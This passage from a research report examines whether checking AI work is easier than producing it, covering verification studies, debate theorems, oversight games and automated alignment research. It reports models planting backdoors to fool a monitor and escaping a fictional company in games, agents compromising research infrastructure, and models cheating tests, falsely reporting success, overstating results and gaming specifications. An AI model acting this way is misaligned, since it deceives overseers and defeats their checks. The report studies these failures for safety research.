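Davidson and colleagues then changed the answers and trained the models on the new ones. When asked a question, the models stopped giving the old answer, but when asked to check an answer, they accepted both the old and the new. In this case the models were more reliable at producing answers than at checking them.

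They found a similar pattern in commercial models. When asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones, for an average of 84%. Random guessing would average 50% on these yes-or-no questions but would almost never produce an exact score. On a scale where guessing is 0% and perfection is 100%, the model scores 68% at checking and 50% at producing, which reduces the gap from 34 percentage points to 18.

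Checking is still useful here. Suppose Alice remembers the right score and Bob a wrong one, and each asks the model to confirm it. If the two verdicts are independent, the model accepts Alice's score and rejects Bob's in $0.80 \times 0.88 = 70.4\%$ of cases, and does the reverse in $0.20 \times 0.12 = 2.4\%$. In the rest it accepts both or neither, which doesn't settle who is right. More reasoning did not meaningfully change the overall accuracy of either checking or producing answers. For subjects that the web covers heavily, such as recent stock market prices, the gap between checking and producing closed because the models did both well.

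### Better writers make errors that are harder to catch

Mathematics and reasoning tasks are closer to research. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much a model gains by checking its own answers. Small models such as Llama-2 7B gained nothing with nearly every method, though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. Medium and large models always gained when they reasoned step by step before scoring an answer. With some methods, the relative gain also grew with the computation used to train the model.

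A supervisor usually has to check someone else's work. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model check answers from all of them. Checkers accepted correct answers more often on easier problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. They missed a substantially larger share of the errors made by strong models than of those made by weak ones.

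This reduces the value of checking as models improve. Suppose a weak model is right half the time, and a checker accepts 80% of its correct answers and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 80% are correct, a gain of 30 percentage points. Suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time, and the same checker accepts 80% of its correct answers but rejects only half of its wrong ones. Then 86% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 6 points. These figures are invented, but Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of effect. Checking by GPT-4o closed about three quarters of the gap between a model with 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion.

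A better checker did not always improve the results. On problems of medium difficulty, models' checking ability rose roughly linearly with their solving ability. On easy problems, more solving ability made little difference to checking, and on hard ones it helped only above a threshold. For some strong writers and very hard problems, GPT-4o as the checker improved the results no more than a model with 7 billion parameters did, and neither improved them much. If checking depends on being able to solve the problem, a weaker supervisor has less of an advantage than the checking claim suggests.

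*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three leading models on open-ended problems in advanced mathematics, which have no short final answer to compare. The models wrote solutions, and human annotators marked each step as right or wrong. The models then marked their own steps. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of its steps accurately than it had written correctly.

This is weaker support for the checking claim than it sounds, because the standard is low. A model that marked every step as right would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were right, so its checking and writing scores would be equal. For its checking score to be higher, it only has to flag more wrong steps than right ones. Suppose a solution has 100 steps, 60 of them right, and the model flags 15 of the 40 wrong steps and 5 of the right ones. It has written 60% of the steps correctly and marked 70%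 correctly, but missed 25 of its 40 errors.

### When the overseer is weaker than the system

Debate was meant to help with this problem. In 2024, Khan et al. and Kenton et al. tested it with language models and found that interacting with a stronger model can make a judge more accurate. Neither result shows how the benefit changes as the gap in ability between the judge and the stronger model grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tried to measure this in 2025.

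In four games, it pitted a "Guard" against a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. In Debate, the Guard judges an argument between two Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, a Houdini adds hidden behaviour to a program and the Guard inspects the program. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping a fictional company.

For each role, the experimenters gave each model an Elo rating, a score used in chess to predict who will win. They wanted to know how much these ratings rise with a model's general ability, which they measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected no improvement until a model can play at all, then steady improvement, then none once it plays perfectly.

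In most of the debate tests, better models were better judges but not more successful debaters. In Mafia, both roles improved, and the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, better models gained more at planting backdoors than at detecting them. The Guard, which tries to detect the backdoors, has the advantage among weaker models, but the fitted lines predict that it loses this advantage among stronger ones. This was partly because better models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no more likely to deceive the Guard.

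The experimenters then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the Guard in general ability, even with the best number of intermediate systems. The estimates were 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate had the highest estimate at 51.7%, but that is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random.

The games were simplified, and the models were told to deceive, so they may not behave like a system that learned to deceive during training. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests, and many would have been obvious to a person. The results are stronger evidence that the balance differs between tasks than that any of the exact percentages are right.

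### Results by task

Experimenters have to know which answers are right to measure how well someone checks them. These studies therefore used invented facts, exam questions, planted flaws, games with a winner, or work short enough for people to mark. None measured whether people can tell sound alignment research from research that is persuasive but unsound, and nobody has an answer key for that task.

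| Task | Checking compared with producing |
|---|---|
| Facts a model has seen rarely | Easier |
| Facts a model has seen often | About equal |
| Facts that have changed | Harder, because models confirm outdated answers |
| Mathematics and reasoning, small models | No gain from checking their own answers |
| Mathematics and reasoning, larger models | Easier, but strong models' errors are harder to catch |
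| Steps in advanced mathematics | Easier by a low standard |
| Summaries | Easier, though models can't always explain the flaws they detect |
| Planted backdoors | Easier among weaker models, probably harder among stronger ones |
| Whether an arbitrary program halts | Impossible in general, though writing one that halts is trivial |
| Alignment research | Disputed and not measured |

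## 2023 to 2026: New theorems for debaters with limited computing power

In the 2018 proof that debate reaches PSPACE, an honest Alice has to write down the snapshot from the halfway point of a run that may last exponentially many steps. In general, she can find that snapshot only by running the program that far, which no trained model could do. From 2023, Irving and others looked for protocols in which an honest debater can win with about as much work as the task requires.

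### Human judgement as an oracle

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call a debate doubly efficient if the honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than the debaters. They see this as formalizing the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

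Their model starts from written instructions that an AI system carries out step by step. One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. A computer can do the statistics, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement. The model treats that judgement as an oracle that returns a person's answer in one step.

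The debaters and the judge may all consult the oracle. A debater does this by using what it learned in training to predict what a person would say, while the judge asks a person. Only the judge's questions count in the theorem, because only they use up human time.

### One disputed step out of 1,000

In the basic protocol, the debate has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including the answers she predicts people would give.
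2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose the review covers 250 studies and the instructions ask four questions about each. Leaving the statistics aside, the review takes 1,000 human judgements. People would have to answer all 1,000 questions to check it without a debate, but only one with a debate. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one entry doesn't follow from the instructions and the earlier entries, and Bob can find it by working through the 1,000 steps himself. If she made no mistake, any step he names will pass the judge's check. If only one entry were wrong, a judge who checked ten steps at random without Bob's help would find it only 1% of the time.

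For a task with $T$ steps, the honest debater needs on the order of $T \log T$ steps of computation, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$. Alice can also propose the plan herself, with a justification that serves as a witness, and the debate checks both. The theorem therefore covers any problem whose solutions people could verify if they had enough time.

This stays within the limit Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, that debaters who run in polynomial time can establish only what someone could write out in full. Competition between the debaters reduces the human labour from 1,000 judgements to one, but here it doesn't enlarge the class of problems they can solve.

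### When people disagree

Two people may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the oracle's answers as random. For each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and the debaters draw an answer with that probability. To do this, each picks a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part. The answer is yes if the result is no larger than Alice's probability. For example, if Alice states 0.75 and the numbers are 0.62 and 0.91, the sum is 1.53, which leaves 0.53, so the answer is yes. Separate copies of the debaters pick the numbers without seeing each other's choice, so the result is random as long as one of the two numbers is.

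This repairs a gap in the 2018 theorem, where Alice could claim that 1,000 fair coins had all come up heads and no single flip would look wrong. Now she can't choose how the coins land. Bob can object only that one of her probabilities is wrong, and the judge decides by asking many raters about that step. If Alice said 75% and the share of raters who say yes is close enough to 75%, she wins.

How small an error the judge must detect depends on the task. Suppose a plan passes only if all 1,000 judgements are favourable. If each judgement is certain to be favourable, the plan always passes, but if each has a 99.9% chance, it passes only 37% of the time. The judge would therefore have to detect an error of a tenth of a percentage point. If the plan needs only a simple majority and each judgement has a 75% chance of being favourable, an error of that size hardly matters.

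The theorem measures this with a constant $K$. If each probability is off by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer is off by at most $K\delta$. $K$ is above 600 in the first example and below 4 in the second. The judge needs on the order of $K^2$ ratings, so the method saves human labour only if $K$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$, which is about 32 for 1,000 steps.

Even for $K = 1$, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem guarantees only that this number stays the same for longer transcripts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked the result with the proof assistant Lean, using somewhat different constants.

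The doubly-efficient debate theorem rests on explicit assumptions. It assumes that the debaters predict human judgement very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say may overestimate AI systems. It also assumes that the oracle is right by definition, so if raters consistently misjudge a certain kind of study, the debate will reproduce their mistake. How to handle an oracle that is wrong on some questions remains an open problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead treats the person as a verifier who may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out, and both rates have to be supplied for each application.

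### Steps that only an AI system can judge

The strongest assumption is that the whole computation breaks down into steps that people can judge. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* defends it in principle, on the grounds that human thinking and AI systems are both forms of computation. According to a widely held thesis, any form of computation can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a version of the AI system's computation that people can judge should be at most polynomially longer than the original.

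A polynomial increase in length can be impractical. If the human version's length is the square of the AI version's, 1,000 steps become a million, and if it is the cube, they become a billion. A model may also have learned a quick rule of thumb from its entire training data, and justifying that rule in human terms might take an argument as long as the data. For a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works before Bob said anything.

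The natural remedy is recursion, in which the debaters expand only the part they disagree about. To study this, the post adds a second oracle to represent the AI system's intuitions. It can answer every question the human oracle can, and more, and it returns "I don't know" to the rest. Any answer it gives can be expanded into a longer series of steps that people can judge.

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 AI steps, each of which would expand into 1,000 human steps. Alice writes down the AI steps, and Bob disputes one. Alice expands that step into its human steps, Bob disputes one of those, and a person checks it. Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million.

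But she can now lie by confidently answering questions for which the AI oracle returns "I don't know". If one of her 1,000 answers is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob has to expand all of them, and the debate is back to a million steps. This is an obfuscated argument, like the false proof that RSA-2048 is prime. It can't arise in the basic protocol, where both debaters can judge every step.

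The post suggests that Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of questions she relies on. If she claims to know which ranges contain a factor of a large number, Bob can multiply two primes he chooses and ask a fresh copy of her about the product. He knows the product's factors, so he can catch her if she answers wrongly. The method works only if Bob can make up questions that he can answer and that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones. But for some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input, it is hard to produce even one puzzle together with its solution.

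A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know" to the test question. The reply was that this would count against Alice only if the test question were about as hard as the real one, and that nobody knew how to make that assumption precise. A different protocol with better properties was already in preparation.

### Betting on where the flaw might be

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents that protocol in simplified form. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. In the next round she splits that subclaim, and the process repeats until she reaches one that a person can judge.

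Bob acts like a bookmaker. If he gives a subclaim a probability of 7/8, Alice can in effect buy a ticket from him for 7/8 that pays 1 if the subclaim is true, or sell him one at the same price. She makes money on average only if she knows something his price doesn't reflect.

Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime, although both debaters know it isn't. She divides the range where its smallest factor could lie into eight parts and makes a subclaim for each part, that the factor isn't there. Bob knows that one of the eight subclaims is false. If he doesn't know which one, he gives each a probability of 7/8. Alice doesn't know either, so she might pick a subclaim at random and bet that Bob's probability is too low. She gains 1/8 seven times out of eight and loses 7/8 once, so on average she gains nothing. In the older recursive debate, Bob would have had to say which part contains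 the factor.

A person's judgement settles only the last bet, and Bob's own next set of probabilities settles each earlier one. This stops him from giving a claim a probability that is incompatible with those he gives its parts. In the example, he is certain that the whole claim is false and that one of its eight parts is false, so his probabilities are consistent.

### Soundness, completeness and stability

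A debate protocol is sound if a dishonest prover can't gain by giving a wrong answer, and complete if an honest prover can win with a right one. In the older recursive debate, obfuscated arguments break soundness, because Bob loses when he can't find the flaw. A judge could restore soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then also reject honest arguments, which breaks completeness.

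The main theorem of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses both. Let $d$ be the number of levels of splitting and $\rho$ a number that measures how sensitive each claim is to errors in its subclaims. For soundness, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob of moderate size can hold her average reward to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

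where $\eta$ is an error that shrinks as Bob gets larger. For completeness, an honest Alice who knows the answers to all her subclaims, and whose argument is stable enough, can expect at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob. Apart from $\eta$, then, an Alice who is right on 90% of questions can't expect more than 90% of what an honest Alice is sure of.

The proof constructs Bob by starting with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever Alice can tell his probabilities from the truth on average, the proof adjusts them. The number of adjustments is limited, so the final Bob isn't much larger than Alice. His size also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. For the eight subclaims in the example, that factor is about 17 million. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can carry out this construction because every adjustment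 uses the true answers. Training would have to find him.

Completeness needs stability because a dishonest Bob can otherwise make a correct proof look obfuscated. Suppose Alice honestly gives a proof with 100 steps, all of which have to be right. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that it could be any of them. He then gives each step a 99% probability of being right and the whole proof a probability of 0. He is only one percentage point off on each step, so Alice earns almost nothing by betting against him. He should give the same probabilities when a 100-step argument really is obfuscated, so the protocol can't tell the two cases apart.

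An argument is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the main claim by at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For the 100-step proof, $\rho$ is 100. It can be much lower for an argument that rests on many pieces of evidence. If a claim counts as established when most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do, then at least 17 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so $\rho$ is about 4. With three levels of splitting, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/256 when $\rho$ is 4, but only 1/100,000,000 when $\rho$ is 100.

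The first version of the theorem, from June 2025, was wrong. It defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given the others, and Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found that the proof failed. They joined as co-authors, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability of each subclaim, as above.

The result belongs in the "theorem" grade, but applying it requires that Alice and Bob have similar abilities and that training reach an equilibrium in which Bob plays nearly his best response to Alice. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, not for each one.

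### Barnes's objection

Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, discussed the protocol with its designers in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her assessment, but the corrected version of the paper kept the title.

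Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving, asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds, since obfuscation now threatened only completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, since anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that looks suspicious. Her 2020 post had asked how to distinguish honest arguments of a certain kind from dishonest ones, and as far as she could see, the new protocol didn't solve the examples in that post.

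Barnes is right about those examples. The honest physics arguments of 2020 were long and depended on every step, and the stability condition excludes such arguments. But the protocol still improves on rejecting all suspicious arguments, because it accepts stable arguments no matter how hard they are for the judge to follow. How useful this is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which the theorem can't establish.

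Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports each basic claim. But a judge would need reason to believe that the evidence is independent, since ten papers that analyse the same faulty data set count as only one piece of evidence. For mathematics, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs and debate only the less exact claims.

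Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, because they are hard to construct or because models can usually support what they know with a short, stable argument, though she gave translation learned without paired texts as a likely exception. Alternatively, someone may find a protocol that detects when the debaters would know which part of an argument is flawed, as when a mathematician can quickly see that a proposed lemma is false.

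Irving thought the experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained human judges who engage deeply with the arguments, and she wanted them to measure whether judges nearly always reach the right answer, not whether debate beats a baseline by a significant margin. Pfau proposed a test in which the judge has to decide whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses a certain other theorem. Only the debaters see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural.

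Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes Alice and Bob are the same model or similar ones. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, or very different from him, she may be able to use arguments he can't defend against.

### Spot checks and a lower bound

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If this sensitivity, $\rho$, is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random for the next round, using weights from the same calculation. If Alice's claim is false, he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a subclaim that she answered wrongly, even if he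 doesn't know which one that is.

The following figures are for a claim that holds if at least 50 of 99 papers support it:

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest that must be wrong if the claim is false | Bob's chance of picking a wrong one | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

With $\rho = 4$ and three levels of splitting, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and about 300 debates are enough to expose it 99% of the time. If every claim split into 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would take 970,299 judgements. Unlike prover-estimator debate, the new protocol works on every question, not just on average, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

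Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound for protocols that treat human judgement as a black box. If even the best way of splitting up a claim has a sensitivity of $\rho$ at each of $d$ levels, and the final questions are all different, then Bob and the judge together need on the order of $\rho^d$ answers from the oracle. For a proof with 1,000 steps that all have to be right, that means on the order of 1,000 answers, which is no improvement on checking every step. This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks only one question, because the bound also counts Bob's predictions of human judgement, and in that protocol he checks all 1,000 steps himself.

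Barnes and Christiano noted in 2020 that spot checks work when a conclusion fails only if many steps are wrong. The lower bound shows that, for debates of this form, spot checks are essentially the best anyone can do without looking inside human judgement. Li and colleagues doubt that the algebraic methods behind IP = PSPACE could help. They leave open whether Bob could use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

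In this protocol, Bob only does a calculation and makes a random choice, which a judge with a computer could do alone. *How to Avoid Debate* removes him, because debate assumes that one of the two AI systems is truthful, which may not be realistic. Its protocols use a single prover and work for robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The paper argues that this condition is natural, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer wouldn't mean much. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that no efficient interactive proof works for every computation with an oracle, because the output may depend on every answer.

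Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made the single-prover approach more efficient with a method similar to cross-examination. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state before asking another, so the model can't adapt its later answers to earlier questions. They tested this on robust computations that consult a classifier of handwritten digits up to 67 million times. The verifier needed a median of about 76 consultations, and the protocol limits the chance of accepting a wrong result to less than one in a trillion. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes outside the restored state, such as in an external file. The experiment used the classifier in place of human judgement and didn't measure how many real tasks are robust.

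The 2026 result that a judge needs to read only on the order of $\log n$ bits still assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that even a judge who uses random numbers must read at least $\log n - 3$ bits if the answer depends on the whole question, so the number can't be made much smaller. One of their open problems is whether reading so few bits is enough when the debaters have limited computing power.

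The new theorems for limited debaters show that an honest debater can always refute a lie with a reasonable amount of computation if people could write out the argument in full. For longer arguments, this guarantee depends on stability or robustness, and a supervisor who wants to rely on it has to show that the argument she is judging has that property. The theorems therefore do not establish the central claim of 2018, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, for arguments in general.

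### What a safety case would still have to show

A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The developer would have to show that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest after deployment, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. A theorem about debate partly supports the second claim but not the other three.

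The theorems describe what happens when debaters play well, so the developer also needs evidence that training explores enough strategies to find good ones and that the model isn't holding back. The post *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* expresses the hope that this will be easier to study as an ordinary problem of optimizing a reward than by trying to define and detect scheming. It also requires that debates be free of obfuscated arguments. For this it relies on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, which it says needs the stability assumption to work. The developer would therefore have to find out how often honest answers to real research questions have stable arguments.

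The sketch also assumes good human input. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, a reader asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. Irving answered that a systematic bias can make even the full tree of judgements wrong, before the debate protocol plays any part. He was particularly concerned about AI systems that do safety research, because people like to believe new safety schemes will work.

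*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes the broader approach. In industries such as aviation or nuclear power, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The paper argues that alignment researchers use the term more narrowly, for an argument they assemble after development to justify deployment.

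## 2025 to 2026: Automated researchers put the claim to use

From 2022 to 2024, Leike and OpenAI defended their plans for automated alignment research with the broad claim that evaluation is easier than generation. From 2025, writers more often asked which research people can evaluate well enough, and how. By 2026 they also had evidence, because AI agents were doing research that people could grade.

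### Which research people can judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an AI system that does alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts. Judging its work would be more like judging a colleague's than a superintelligence's. He still thinks weak evaluation could be a fundamental barrier, because it's hard to get an AI system to do a task if nobody can tell whether the system has done it.

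People judge different kinds of research in different ways. Some projects aim to raise a number, such as a benchmark score, and anyone can see whether it went up. Many others are like ordinary science, where reviewers ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a theory's predictions came true. Carlsmith calls research conceptual if neither experiments nor formal methods can yet settle whether it is right, so people can only judge it by thinking about it. His examples include research agendas, threats that nobody can test for yet, and overall safety cases. He worries about this kind most, because people have a poor record of reaching agreement in philosophy and political debate. A conceptual breakthrough can stop being conceptual in this sense, as relativity did by making predictions about Mercury that astronomers could check.

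Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. AI researchers can read and change any part of a model and repeat experiments quickly, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. He therefore uses the features of particular tasks, rather than complexity theory, to argue for the checking claim's practical conclusion.

For the rest, he partly replaces checking the output with studying the process behind it. Someone can judge whether a string theory textbook is reliable by reading it, or by looking at the professors who wrote it and how others reviewed it. Similarly, researchers could train an AI system on easy problems that people can check, measure how well it does on harder ones, and use the trend to predict its behaviour on problems nobody can check. The prediction is worthless if the system deliberately behaves well during the tests,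 so they would have to rule that out first.

Carlsmith also doubts that AI assistance can improve a judge without limit. Average crowd workers might never be able to evaluate new string theory, however many debates and explanations they get. Researchers could at least measure the limit, for instance by inserting errors into philosophical arguments and counting how many the assisted judges catch. But these errors, like the bugs Leike's team planted in programs, may not resemble the ones an AI system would make by itself.

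### What OpenAI and Anthropic rely on

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, and it says such a system could also do alignment research.

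It assumes that people can do the judging, since they still decide which ideas and results to pursue and whether to deploy a system, but it doesn't state the checking claim or argue for it. If that assumption fails, the safeguard is OpenAI's promise to slow or halt work on systems it can't make safe enough. In July, it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure. But restrictions on one model need not slow research as a whole. When OpenAI tightened security for its Astra models in August, the computing power used for their reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

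Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. These statements describe how much Anthropic delegates but don't cover how well anyone checks the results. David Africa, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, had the impression that Anthropic favours research it can scale up, such as ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive experiment on a large model, and is less hopeful about splitting tasks into parts.

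Leike, who works at Anthropic, has also moved towards distinguishing between tasks. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) adopt his spectrum from "crisp" to "fuzzy" tasks in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks lack them and experts may disagree about the results. Supporters of the checking claim can use this distinction to specify which tasks they mean, which makes the claim narrower and testable.

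### The objection that testing is not enough

In *Automation collapse* (2024), Irving and his co-authors argue that developers would save less work than it seems by testing the products of automated safety research instead of judging the research itself. Under this approach, an AI system would invent new ways to train safe models, and people would keep whichever ones produced models that passed a set of safety tests.

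Passing the tests is reassuring only if people have good reason to think that an unsafe model would fail them. That reason has to cover the AI researcher, the tools it can use, and the tests. But anyone who has such a reason has in effect designed a safety method by hand and left the details to AI, so the automated plan needs the same scrutiny as a human-written one. It also faces the familiar problems, including obfuscated arguments and questions that people consistently get wrong.

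Alternatively, people can also check the AI system's methods and reasoning. This avoids the collapse but demands much more of people. Suppose the system reports a conversation in which a new model behaves badly. It may have found a real problem, or it may have searched through thousands of rewordings for one that would almost never occur in practice. To tell which, a reviewer has to understand how the system found the conversation and what makes a conversation realistic.

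According to the objection, running a test and reading the score are easy, but showing that the score is evidence of safety is hard. One commenter on *Automation collapse* observed that this holds for any way of producing a model, since observations support a conclusion only with an argument that links the two. The commenter added that the argument might be trivial in some cases, and that a plan in which people approve the AI system's reasoning also needs an argument for why their approval is reliable.

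Irving and his co-authors do not rule out automation, which might still make progress much faster, but they suggest looking for a simpler scheme that the same safety argument would cover. For example, developers could train one model to rewrite conversations until another model misbehaves, instead of letting an AI researcher design its own experiments. When a reader asked about this, the reply was that such a scheme might not always exist but was worth searching for.

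Carlsmith in effect offers a partial answer. He points out that every safety case for a system that must not fail goes beyond the data, but that rocket engineers and nuclear safety experts manage this by extending a rich understanding of cases they have tested. The answer works only if alignment researchers gain an equally good understanding, and they would have to judge whether they have it before relying on it.

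### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the kind of delegation these plans involve. They gave AI agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers and asked an author of each paper to review what the agents wrote. The reviewers had worked on the questions for months, and the agents could not find the answers online. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that its data have changed.

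Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with hypotheses much like those of the human authors, then abandoned them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all of the same failures.

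The experiment also gives the checking claim some support. Each agent could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper. Over fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. For example, the reviewer and the experts both noticed that the traits in the personas paper looked hand-picked. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems judge research better than they do it. But they add that the evidence is weak, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

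AI review did not make the research good. The AI reviewer listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. A more lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. In Leike's plan, people reading such reports would have to notice when an agent gave too much weight to its most favourable critic.

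Checking the agents' work took a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because a thorough review takes an expert days. They report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they then spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. Leike had estimated about 12 hours of reviewing for a conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues had also already worked out their own answers, an advantage that supervisors of new alignment research would lack.

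### Research with a score

Checking is easier when the result is a number. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment in which AI models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which the AI models had never seen, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The experimenters measured how much of the human method's improvement each model's invention achieved.

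GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models' write-ups overstated their results, which is why Owen and Bye chose the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A supervisor with only the write-ups could have been misled. The experimenters could measure the results in a way that left little room for argument because they had chosen a task with a score and already had a human result for comparison.

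A score has to measure the right thing, and an agent that can't earn it honestly may cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests of their own models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. The experimenters ran each solution 200 times to get a reliable score, but as the title indicates, the model that set the record was also the best at exploiting the wording of its instructions.

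AI agents have worked on at least one alignment problem in this way. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

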